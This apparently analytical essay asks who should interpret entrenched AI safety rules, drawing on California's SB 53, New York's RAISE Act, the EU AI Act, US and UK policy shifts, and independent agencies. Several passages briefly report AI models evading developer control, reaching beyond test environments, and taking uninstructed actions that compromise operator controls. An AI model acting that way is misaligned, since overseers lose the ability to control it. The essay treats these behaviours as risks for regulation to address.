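# Who Interprets AI Safety Floors: Expert Agencies, Courts or Legislatures

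## What an AI safety floor is and who can change its meaning

An AI safety floor is a minimum safety rule for artificial intelligence that lawmakers have made harder to change than ordinary law. For example, a floor might forbid companies from releasing a model that gives expert help in making a biological weapon, and let the legislature lift that ban only by a two-thirds vote. Floors are meant to keep some protection in place when governments change.

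Lawyers call the added difficulty entrenchment, which means protecting a rule from repeal or amendment by an ordinary majority. Constitutions are the familiar example. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The California Privacy Rights Act, which voters passed by ballot in 2020, has a milder form of entrenchment. The legislature can amend it by simple majority only if the amendment furthers the law's purpose, so legislators can raise that floor on their own but need the voters' consent to lower it.

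Entrenchment protects a floor's wording, but someone still has to decide what the wording covers. The floor's interpreter is the body whose reading is final in practice. "Safety" can be read too broadly or too narrowly. Partisan expansion means reading a floor to cover a value that the political parties dispute, without evidence of the kind of harm its drafters wrote it for. For example, a government may call speech it dislikes unsafe. Partisan contraction means reading a floor so narrowly, for political reasons, that it no longer covers harms it was written for. For example, a government close to the AI industry may find that hardly anything is unsafe.

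American readers may know "floor" in another sense, from disputes over preemption (the power of federal law to displace state law). Buzbee (2009), a law professor, describes a federal floor as a standard that prevents states from choosing laxer rules but lets them choose stricter ones. A federal ceiling, which has been far less common, rules out stricter ones. In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, Buzbee (2007) argues that floors and ceilings have fundamentally different institutional implications, although they first appear to be two uses of the same power. A preemption floor determines what each level of government may do, and Congress can repeal it by an ordinary vote. A safety floor, as the term is used here, limits what a later majority can do to an earlier majority's rule, though a single statute could be both kinds of floor.

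### Three questions inside one decision

A safety determination is a decision that a given AI system, capability or output does or does not fall below the floor. It looks like one judgement, but it has three questions inside it:

- How likely is the harm, and how severe would it be? (fact)
- How much risk of that size is acceptable? (value)
- Does the text cover this kind of harm at all? (law)

Suppose tests show that a new model helps novices through several steps of growing a dangerous virus. Biologists can estimate how much the help matters and how bad an outbreak would be. They can't determine by experiment whether a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of that outbreak is tolerable in a model that also speeds up vaccine research. Someone must also interpret the phrase "assistance in the creation of a biological weapon" to decide whether it includes help with steps that are also routine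 laboratory work.

Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *s* its severity, *t* the highest acceptable level of risk and *H* the set of harms that the text covers. A system falls below the floor when the harm belongs to *H* and the risk *R*(*p*, *s*) is greater than *t*. The values of *p* and *s* are factual questions, *t* is a value question and *H* is a legal question. The EU's AI Act, the union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), but it gives no formula for *R*. The obvious choice is to multiply *p* by *s*, but anyone who thinks a small chance of a catastrophe is worse than that product suggests would choose a different function, so the choice of *R* is also a value question.

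One body need not answer all three questions. A testing laboratory could estimate *p* and *s*, a legislature could write *t* into the statute, and a court could settle *H*. In practice, the questions are hard to separate. A scientist deciding how much evidence to require before reporting a danger is weighing false alarms against missed dangers, which is a value judgement. Interpreting a statutory word like "material" can involve parts of all three questions. People therefore often argue first about which question a dispute belongs to, because calling it technical tends to send it to an agency and calling it legal tends to send it to a court.

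### The nearest real texts

The existing rules closest to a safety floor are ordinary laws, and none of them is entrenched. California and New York can repeal theirs by the usual majorities, and the EU can amend its AI Act through its normal legislative procedure. These laws are still the best available evidence of how lawmakers put AI safety into words.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has it (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must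 arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

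The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

California's legislature itself answered half of the value question, by setting numerical thresholds for severity, and most of the legal question, by limiting the law to a fixed list of behaviours. Biased hiring decisions and political misinformation are not on that list, and an official who wanted to bring either under the law would have to argue against its plain words. Some serious harms are also hard to fit under the law. A model that cheated a million people out of a thousand dollars each would do a billion dollars of damage, but possibly in a million separate incidents rather than one. Large-scale manipulation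 of an election would count only if it involved one of the listed behaviours and also crossed the casualty or damage threshold.

SB 53 gives no figure for how probable a "material" risk must be, so companies initially supply their own. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as one that trusts companies to build suitable risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The regulated company is therefore the first to interpret "catastrophic risk", and how far its interpretation stands depends on how closely anyone checks it. SB 53 also falls short of a floor in the full sense because its main duties are to write, publish, follow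 and report, and it has no rule against releasing a model above a certain level of risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two definitions as the same, and the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) supports that reading. The states differ in who may elaborate on the definition. New York's act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services with a general power to make rules implementing the act. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has a much narrower power, to recognise federal reporting rules as equivalent to the state's own. The definition could therefore come to mean different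 things in the two states without either legislature voting again.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines "systemic risk" without a casualty or damage figure. It is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, gives an expressly incomplete list of examples. They include weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, as well as disinformation, discriminatory bias and negative effects on democratic processes.

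The examples in this wording already include politically disputed subjects. The main limit on its scope is the phrase about high-impact capabilities. A bias that small, old models share with the newest ones is arguably not specific to those capabilities, and so not systemic. But this limit shifts with the technology, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. On a literal reading, a model could cease to qualify because its competitors improved. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a particular model belongs in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

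The European wording can cover an unforeseen danger as soon as someone documents it, but it can cover a contested value about as easily. California's wording excludes contested values and may also exclude unforeseen dangers. Both need an interpreter, whose discretion in California is mostly over the meaning of words like "material" and "single incident" but in Europe extends to what counts as a harm.

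### Why entrenchment raises the stakes

A party that wants to weaken a floor can try to amend the text, which takes political effort *A*, or try to get the interpreter to read it differently through appointments, lawsuits and pressure on budgets, which takes effort *R*. It will usually take the easier route, so the floor is only as firm as the smaller of the two. Entrenchment raises *A*, but once *A* is greater than *R*, raising it further adds no protection because the party will work on changing the interpretation instead.

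The US Constitution shows the pattern. It was last amended in 1992, but in 2022 the Supreme Court overturned its 1973 ruling that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The parties have fought bitterly over who sits on the Court. One country with unusually powerful judges is weak evidence for a general law of politics, but parties in other countries also have an incentive to fight over who interprets the law.

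Mistakes in interpreting an entrenched floor also last longer. The legislature can correct an agency's misreading of an ordinary statute in the next session by a simple majority, but correcting a misreading of an entrenched floor takes the same supermajority as any other amendment. The requirement that drafters meant to protect the rule therefore also protects a partisan reading of it. California's privacy law has a version of this problem, because legislators and courts can disagree about whether an amendment "furthers" privacy.

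Entrenchment may also make officials interpret a floor more carefully, because they know their errors will be hard to undo. Drafters can also use precise terms, which leave less to interpret, but such terms go out of date quickly in this field. A computing threshold such as 10^26 operations can stop identifying the dangerous models within a few years. This is presumably why SB 53 has a state department give yearly advice on which models and firms it should cover (though not on what counts as a catastrophic risk). Entrenching the number would prevent such updates. Drafters could instead entrench a phrase like "the most dangerous models", but then whoever interprets the phrase would decide which models it covers.

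### Four ways to change a floor

Amendment changes the wording of a floor. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on December 19 and signed the replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement moved the start date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to January 1, 2027. It also replaced the act's central harm term with "catastrophic risk" and changed which companies the act covers, dropping a test based on spending on computing, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It should not be possible to revise an entrenched floor that quickly.

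A higher legislature can also override a law without changing its text. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would preempt state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI firms. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, but not yet its full text, according to Targeted News Service. Entrenching a safety floor in a state constitution would not prevent a federal override, because federal law prevails over state constitutions as well as state statutes.

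A new interpretation can change what a rule means for every later case without changing its words, and small differences in reading can matter a great deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the casualty and damage threshold and the three model behaviours as four alternatives, but the statute requires the threshold together with one of the behaviours. The difference hardly matters to a reader who wants the gist. If a regulator adopted the summary's reading, though, any foreseeable and material risk of a model evading its user's control would be "catastrophic", even where nobody could be hurt.

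Application is the decision in a single case. An evaluator may accept the usual meaning of "material risk" and still conclude that a particular model does not pose one, perhaps by demanding more evidence than the last evaluator did. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, but a run of them in one direction changes the floor as surely as an amendment would. Outsiders may struggle to notice the change. Under California's SB 53, for example, companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the official annual report on them contains only anonymised totals.

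Officials can leave a safety floor unenforced without deciding what it means. The New York act lets the attorney general decide whether to sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. If the attorney general does nothing, the duty remains law but the developer can ignore it without penalty. Federal courts in the United States rarely intervene when an agency fails to enforce a rule, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that an agency's decision not to enforce is presumptively beyond their review.

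Entrenchment blocks only amendment, which is the most public of these ways to change a floor's meaning. An amendment produces a recorded vote, and a new interpretation usually produces a document. A skewed application may be recorded only in a confidential file, and non-enforcement may not be recorded at all.

### The candidate interpreters

Expert agencies, such as New York's new office, are public bodies with technical staff and legal powers. Much of the argument about them concerns insulation, the legal features that shield a body from political control. These include fixed terms, protected funding and for-cause removal, which means an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In the United States, the major questions doctrine also requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance.

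Standards bodies are organisations, often private, that write technical specifications which laws may then adopt. Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, already give these specifications a role by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry consensus" practices. A committee that defines a competent test for weapons assistance may settle more real cases than the statute does.

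Courts interpret the law when someone brings them a dispute. They may decide its meaning themselves or show deference, which means accepting another body's reasonable reading or finding in place of their own. They can also conduct pretext review to check whether a measure defended on safety grounds really serves safety.

Legislatures write the rules and can usually settle a dispute over what a rule means by passing a clearer text. A simple majority loses that power when the floor is entrenched, but it keeps its influence over budgets, hearings and often appointments, which all affect how the other three interpret the floor.

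## Telling partisan expansion from honest updating

Honest updating means extending a safety floor because new evidence shows another route to the harm it names. Suppose lawmakers ban models that could cause mass deaths, perhaps with engineered viruses in mind, and researchers later show that a model can help an attacker cut off a city's power for weeks in winter. An interpreter who then applies the ban to models that can help attack power grids has added a route, but the harm is still mass death.

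Partisan expansion requires both a value that the parties dispute and a lack of evidence linking it to the harm in the text. A regulator who wrongly concludes that image generators could start a pandemic has made a mistake, but not a partisan one. An official who sincerely believes that the other side's ideas get people killed, but can't show it, is still expanding the floor in a partisan way, because the definition doesn't depend on motive. A government that acts on good evidence of a real danger in an AI company's model is updating honestly, even if it dislikes the company.

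Narrowing a floor can be honest too. Careful trials might show that novices using a certain kind of model get no closer to building a weapon than novices using a search engine, and an interpreter could then reasonably stop treating that kind of model as dangerous. Partisan contraction differs in having a political motive. The definition has to include that motive because a cautious scientist and an official doing industry a favour could sign the same decision and give the same reason, that the evidence was not yet sufficient.

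That makes contraction harder to prove than expansion. Contraction is also easier to hide. An interpreter who wants to expand a floor usually has to add a harm to *H*, the set of harms the floor covers, and others can see the addition. One who wants to contract it can leave *H* alone and raise *t*, the acceptable level of risk, or keep disputing estimates of *p*, the probability of harm.

### Three test cases

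Imagine that a legislature has entrenched a ban on releasing AI models that pose "an unreasonable risk of mass-casualty harm". Three interpreters read it as follows:

- **Case A:** A government reads the ban to cover election misinformation. It argues that models can produce convincing lies about candidates and vote counts, that such lies can set off violence, and that the violence could kill many people.
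- **Case B:** A later government, from the other party, reads it to cover ideologically biased output. It argues that a model trained to put ideology ahead of facts will give dangerous answers when lives depend on them.
- **Case C:** A regulator reads it to cover AI systems that automate AI research. The regulator argues that such systems could produce stronger models faster than people can test them, and that one of those models might help to build a weapon or escape human control.

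Each argument is a chain of steps ending in mass death, and it is easy to build one for almost anything. But an interpreter can't dismiss A and B just because their chains are long, since the chain in C is about as long. Three steps with a one-in-ten chance each still give a one-in-a-thousand chance overall, a risk many people would call unreasonable if thousands might die. The interpreter has to weigh the evidence for each step and how much the model adds to existing risks, since people lied about elections and rioted over them long before language models existed.

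Case A would also look different under another text, because whether a reading is partisan depends on the text being interpreted. An official who applied the EU's AI Act to election lies, for example, could cite its preamble's mention of disinformation.

### Three tests and their weaknesses

An interpreter can test a reading by stating it as a general rule and asking whether it would still be acceptable if the opposing party applied it. In case A, the rule is roughly that a government may block a model for spreading political claims that the government considers false and inflammatory. Few politicians would give that power to their opponents. Case B has the same problem, because each party has its own view of which outputs are ideological. Case C does better, because whether a system can carry out AI research depends little on who is in office.

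But the result depends heavily on how the interpreter words the rule. "Protecting elections from lies" sounds acceptable to either party. People also tend to overestimate their own consistency, and nobody can check their answer until power changes hands. Swapping the parties can count against a good reading if one party doesn't believe that AI could help anyone make a biological weapon. It can also let through a bad one if both parties depend on donations from AI companies, because both may then accept a reading under which hardly anything is dangerous.

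A more direct test is to ask for evidence of the harm named in the text. In case A, the government would need evidence that claims produced by models make mass killing more likely. Showing that voters saw false claims, or even believed them, wouldn't be enough. In case B, the government would need evidence that biased models influence decisions on which many lives depend.

The worst new dangers have no track record, so a regulator who waited for casualties would have to reject case C and the first instance of every other danger. Indirect evidence can help, such as laboratory tests of what a system can do and records of models evading controls, but someone has to decide how much is enough, and a party that wants contraction can always ask for another study. The government may also keep the evidence to itself. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported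 in September that the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August. According to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026), plaintiffs sued federal agencies amid allegations that the framework could be hiding corruption. Whether or not the allegations are true, outsiders can't judge evidence gathered under rules they haven't seen.

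The remaining test is whether the measure that follows from the reading would reduce the harm. A government might correctly find that a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, then demand that the model be politically balanced, which would do nothing about the virus. Similarly, if the model in case B did give deadly advice in emergencies, testing it on emergencies would help more than retraining its answers about race. Case C may also fail this test. The imagined floor bans only the release of models, and a company can automate its research with a system it never releases, so the ban might miss much of the danger the regulator had in mind.

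An honest measure can fail this test because predictions about what a rule will achieve are often wrong. A partisan measure can pass it, as when a government shuts down only the company whose owner funds its opponents and so removes whatever risk that company posed. It therefore also helps to ask whether a narrower measure would have worked. These checks do little to detect contraction, because there is often no measure to examine.

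On these tests, A and B look like partisan expansion unless their governments produce much better evidence than the arguments above. C is harder to classify because the parties don't obviously disagree about the value at stake, which is survival. If the regulator is wrong about the evidence, its reading may be an ordinary error. The reading could become partisan later if one party adopted the AI industry's cause and the other opposed it.

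### How the official scope moved between 2023 and 2025

Governments have redrawn the boundaries of "AI safety" several times by writing new orders and guidance. These changes show what different governments might want an entrenched text to cover, but they aren't partisan expansion or contraction in the strict sense, because the governments didn't have to interpret such a text.

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which set out eight guiding principles. The principle that AI must be "safe and secure" covered biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and other national security dangers. "Equity and civil rights" had a separate principle, but the order did not fully separate discrimination from safety. It defined red-teaming (structured attempts to find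 a system's flaws) to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which made discrimination part of the ordinary work of safety testers. Its opening section also named bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible use. Biden's reason was that Americans had already seen AI deepen discrimination, from "hiring to housing to healthcare".

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database CounselStack. He issued another order that month telling officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had made under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025).

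The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to revise its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The stated reason was that developers should build AI systems with "freedom of speech and expression in mind" and that government policy should not interfere with that.

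Official testing still covered political content, however. The same plan directed the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute, to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. This requires officials to judge the politics of a model's output, even if it can be defended as security work against a foreign rival.

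NIST has been slow to carry out its instruction. In August 2026, its website still showed NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), under a notice that a revision was in progress. The framework treats "safe" and "fair" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, much as Biden's order separated safety from equity. Most of the AI Action Plan was also unfinished. An audit in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by August 27 the administration had completed a public output for only seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented another 54.

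On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He gave accuracy as his reason, writing that ideological agendas built into models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output" and that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". He was blunter in person, saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

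One of the order's examples comes close to case B. A model had asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The deaths are imaginary, and Trump used the example to argue that the model was unreliable, without claiming that it had endangered anyone. A government that wanted to use a mass-casualty floor against biased models would have to claim that they endanger people and support that claim.

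Both presidents condemned discrimination by AI but meant different things by it. Biden was mainly concerned with people "already too often denied equal opportunity". Trump counted "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as part of DEI itself, and complained that a model wouldn't make images celebrating the achievements of white people. A new government could therefore keep the exact wording of a floor against "discriminatory AI" while reversing many of its targets.

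The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, though its language is broader. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work. The models agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly through disclosure, such as by showing the agency their system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a model). The White House budget director set out the detailed rules in December 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House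 Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026) objected that the rules let vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

In Britain, the parties played the opposite roles from the ones an American might expect. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A Labour minister, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wanted it to concentrate on serious risks to national security and on crime, which he presented as a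 way to help the economy grow.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better matched what the team had always done, and that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. This is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, although an institute's remit can be wider than its daily work. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, Sunak's government had already given priority to misuse and loss of control at its AI safety summit. One critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

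Some subjects stayed in scope through all these changes. Biden's order defined its most dangerous class of models partly by whether they could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Trump's Action Plan kept the testing for weapons and cyber risks and called for research on controlling AI systems. Kyle also kept weapons and cyberattacks in scope, and warned Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves".

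The Trump administration has since widened its own scope in a way that looks like honest updating. In September 2026, the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes a commitment to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this language followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The next month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.) Partisan advantage is an unlikely explanation for these changes, because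 no change of government prompted them and Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules. The documents also give the regulator in case C some support, because they show official concern about AI escaping human control. But they are about agents that exceed their instructions, so an AI system that automates research exactly as its developer asked would not be a control incident.

### Whether a neutral line exists

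An obvious objection is that no floor is neutral, because choosing a risk threshold and choosing which harms to count are both value judgments. Someone who believes that biased medical software shortens thousands of lives could fairly ask why a floor should cover sudden deaths in one disaster but not scattered deaths over a decade. That person would see a floor limited to mass-casualty events as already partisan, and "partisan expansion" as a label its supporters use to exclude the deaths that concern other people.

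Much of this is right, but some readings are still better than others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a similar problem in 1958, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. People can argue about whether roller skates are vehicles, but a car plainly is one. Similarly, a model that gives a novice working instructions for a pandemic virus clearly falls under "mass-casualty harm", and a model that describes a tax plan unfairly clearly does not. Case C is borderline, and reasonable interpreters could disagree about it for years, but the other two cases would remain clear.

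Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would apply if veterans wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. Fuller's point makes the line less mechanical, but it doesn't help the governments in cases A and B much, because the purpose of a mass-casualty floor is to prevent mass casualties. The legislature made a contestable value choice when it picked that harm. Someone who thinks it chose badly can campaign to amend the floor, but an interpreter who adds a different harm makes a new choice without the supermajority that the floor's rules require.

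This reply works better for *H* than for *t*. The words "mass-casualty" settle most questions about which harms count, but "unreasonable" leaves the interpreter to decide how much risk to accept. One government might tolerate a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a catastrophe and its successor only one in a million, and none of the three tests would show that either was partisan. The clear case of contraction is a government that sets the acceptable risk so high that no model could ever fall below the floor.

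## The case for independent expert agencies

When two governments disagree about whether to accept a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a catastrophe, a legislature can take the decision away from both and give it to specialists. Congress did something like this in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, quote a congressman who thought a commission much better than trying to "fix in advance by inflexible law" every rule for so complex a business. Supporters of an AI safety commission could say the same about AI. Their argument has four premises:

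1. Safety questions are largely technical.
2. Experts judge technical questions better than politicians or judges do.
3. Insulation keeps that judgement steady when governments change.
4. Enough accountability remains.

The argument depends on both expertise and independence, and an agency can have one without the other. For example, a president can employ excellent scientists and fire them at will, and a commissioner who can't be fired may know little about the subject.

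### What experts know

Much of a safety determination is technical. To estimate *p* and *s* (the probability and severity of a harm), someone has to design tests, run them on the model and interpret the results. Legislators rarely have time for this work, and few judges are trained to do it. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," while deliberating over a case about air pollution rules (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

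The premise fails for *t*, the acceptable level of risk, because it is a value question. Justice Neil Gorsuch made the general point in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that ended job protection for the heads of most federal regulators. He wrote that making policy almost always involves trading one value against another, even when experts do it. A defender of agencies can reply that nobody can choose a sensible *t* without understanding the danger, and that a legislature can't choose one in advance for dangers nobody has thought of. That seems right, but it is a reason to let experts advise on *t*, and perhaps set it provisionally, not to give them the final say.

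Good forecasters are also harder to identify in AI than in weather, where they find out the next day whether they were right. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback, and they disagree enormously. A president who must appoint an expert can therefore find a well-qualified person with almost any view. Many of the people who know the most also work for the companies that the agency would regulate. Experts should still be better than politicians at interpreting test results, but their advantage is smaller when they have to predict what untested systems will do.

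None of this requires independence. As Devins and Lewis point out, Congress left the environment, food and drugs to agencies under the president's control, and those subjects are at least as complex as railways. They think Congress usually insulates an agency because it distrusts the president. In 1971 Richard Nixon proposed a consumer safety agency inside a cabinet department. Democrats in Congress worried about his ties to business and instead created an independent commission with staggered seven-year terms. Distrust of whoever holds office is also the reason for having a safety floor at all, so this history doesn't discredit insulation, but it does make an agency's independence weak evidence of its expertise.

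### How insulation works

Jamison (2026) argues in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* that independence is a bundle of features, not a yes-or-no matter. Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, lists several, such as boards with fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and a place outside the president's departments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had most of these features until 2025, so it is a convenient model for a hypothetical AI safety commission.

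The FTC has five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for seven-year terms. The terms are staggered, so a new president starts with commissioners chosen by earlier presidents, and on average just under three of the five terms expire during a four-year presidency. Turnover is slower at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, where seven governors serve fourteen-year terms and only two terms normally end in four years.

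No more than three FTC commissioners may belong to the same party. Commissioners from the other party have access to the agency's evidence and can dissent publicly, though the majority can still ignore them. At an AI regulator, such members could expose a partisan reading of the safety floor before it became settled practice.

For-cause removal lets commissioners use their own judgment throughout their terms. The FTC's statute allows a president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so one who votes against the president's wishes should keep the job. Independent funding protects an agency from legislators who would cut its budget because it annoyed their donors. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, but most commissions have to ask Congress for money.

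In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the rest of the bundle loses force without removal protection, because a president can get around a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the opposing party. When the Supreme Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

### Whether insulation keeps judgement steady

Devins and Lewis initially suspected that insulation hardly worked, because commissioners left so often that a new president could quickly fill a commission with sympathisers, including some from the other party. To test this, they collected data on twelve commissions, including the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush.

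The data contradicted them. After the White House changed parties, commissioners from the losing party left about four and a half months before their terms ended, on average, while those from the new president's party left about eleven months early. Opposition senators had also learned to hold up nominations until the president filled their party's seats with people loyal to it. But polarisation helped the president once he had a majority on a commission, which took nine or ten months on average. A commissioner's party was a fairly weak guide to his views before 1980 but later became a strong one, so a president with a majority could usually count on its agreement.

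On this evidence, insulation produces delay and organised opposition, but not neutrality. But the study counted only vacancies and party labels, and did not measure whether insulated commissions made better decisions. Its data also come from a period when presidents rarely tested the removal rules.

In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), law professors Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel studied party-balance rules by using campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 appointees to 23 agencies under six presidents. A president who has to appoint someone from the other party could in theory choose a member who agrees with him, but they found that presidents now mostly end up with real opponents. The rules have had more effect as the parties have moved apart. This helps put a watchdog inside the agency, but it is less useful for getting scientists appointed, because the seats go to committed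 partisans.

Opposing parties can also leave an agency unable to act. At the end of 2007, the Senate was deadlocked over nominees to the Federal Election Commission, which was about to lose its quorum. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not issue new rules because it had no chair. An AI regulator in that position couldn't apply a safety floor to a new danger, so a party that wanted contraction would only have to block nominees.

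Feinstein and Wood (2023), in *Divided Agencies*, find that civil servants tend to be politically moderate and can steady an agency when its heads swing between left and right. Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, is more sceptical of formal design, arguing that political give-and-take matters more than statutes or the Supreme Court's rulings on removal. He also argues that Congress gave ground to presidents as power shifted from often bipartisan committees to party leaders. If he is right, even a well-designed commission will struggle when legislators put their party before their institution.

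Supporters of independent agencies most often point to central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had much lower inflation, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. The theory is that politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election and leave the inflation for later. A government might similarly be tempted to allow a lucrative but dangerous model and leave its successor to deal with any accident.

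Other research made the link look weaker. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) found, with a larger set of countries, that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better than legal independence did. The economist Adam Posen argued that a financial sector hostile to inflation produces both low inflation and an independent bank. If so, copying Germany's central bank law would not give a country Germany's low inflation. Even if the original finding holds, central banks are easier to judge than AI regulators, because anyone can compare published inflation figures with the bank's target. Nobody publishes the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, so a regulator that is too lax looks the same as a good one until something goes wrong.

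### Two rulings on the same day

In March 2025 Donald Trump tested the legal basis for insulating agencies from presidential control by firing the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the statute that protected her. The Supreme Court suspended that order and ruled against her 6–3 on June 29, 2026.

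Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the structure of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. The president needs subordinates to do that, and Roberts reasoned that a president can't answer for subordinates he can't dismiss. Roberts found the same understanding in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a postmaster. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties. The majority called all of this executive power and concluded that the president must be able to fire the people who exercise it.

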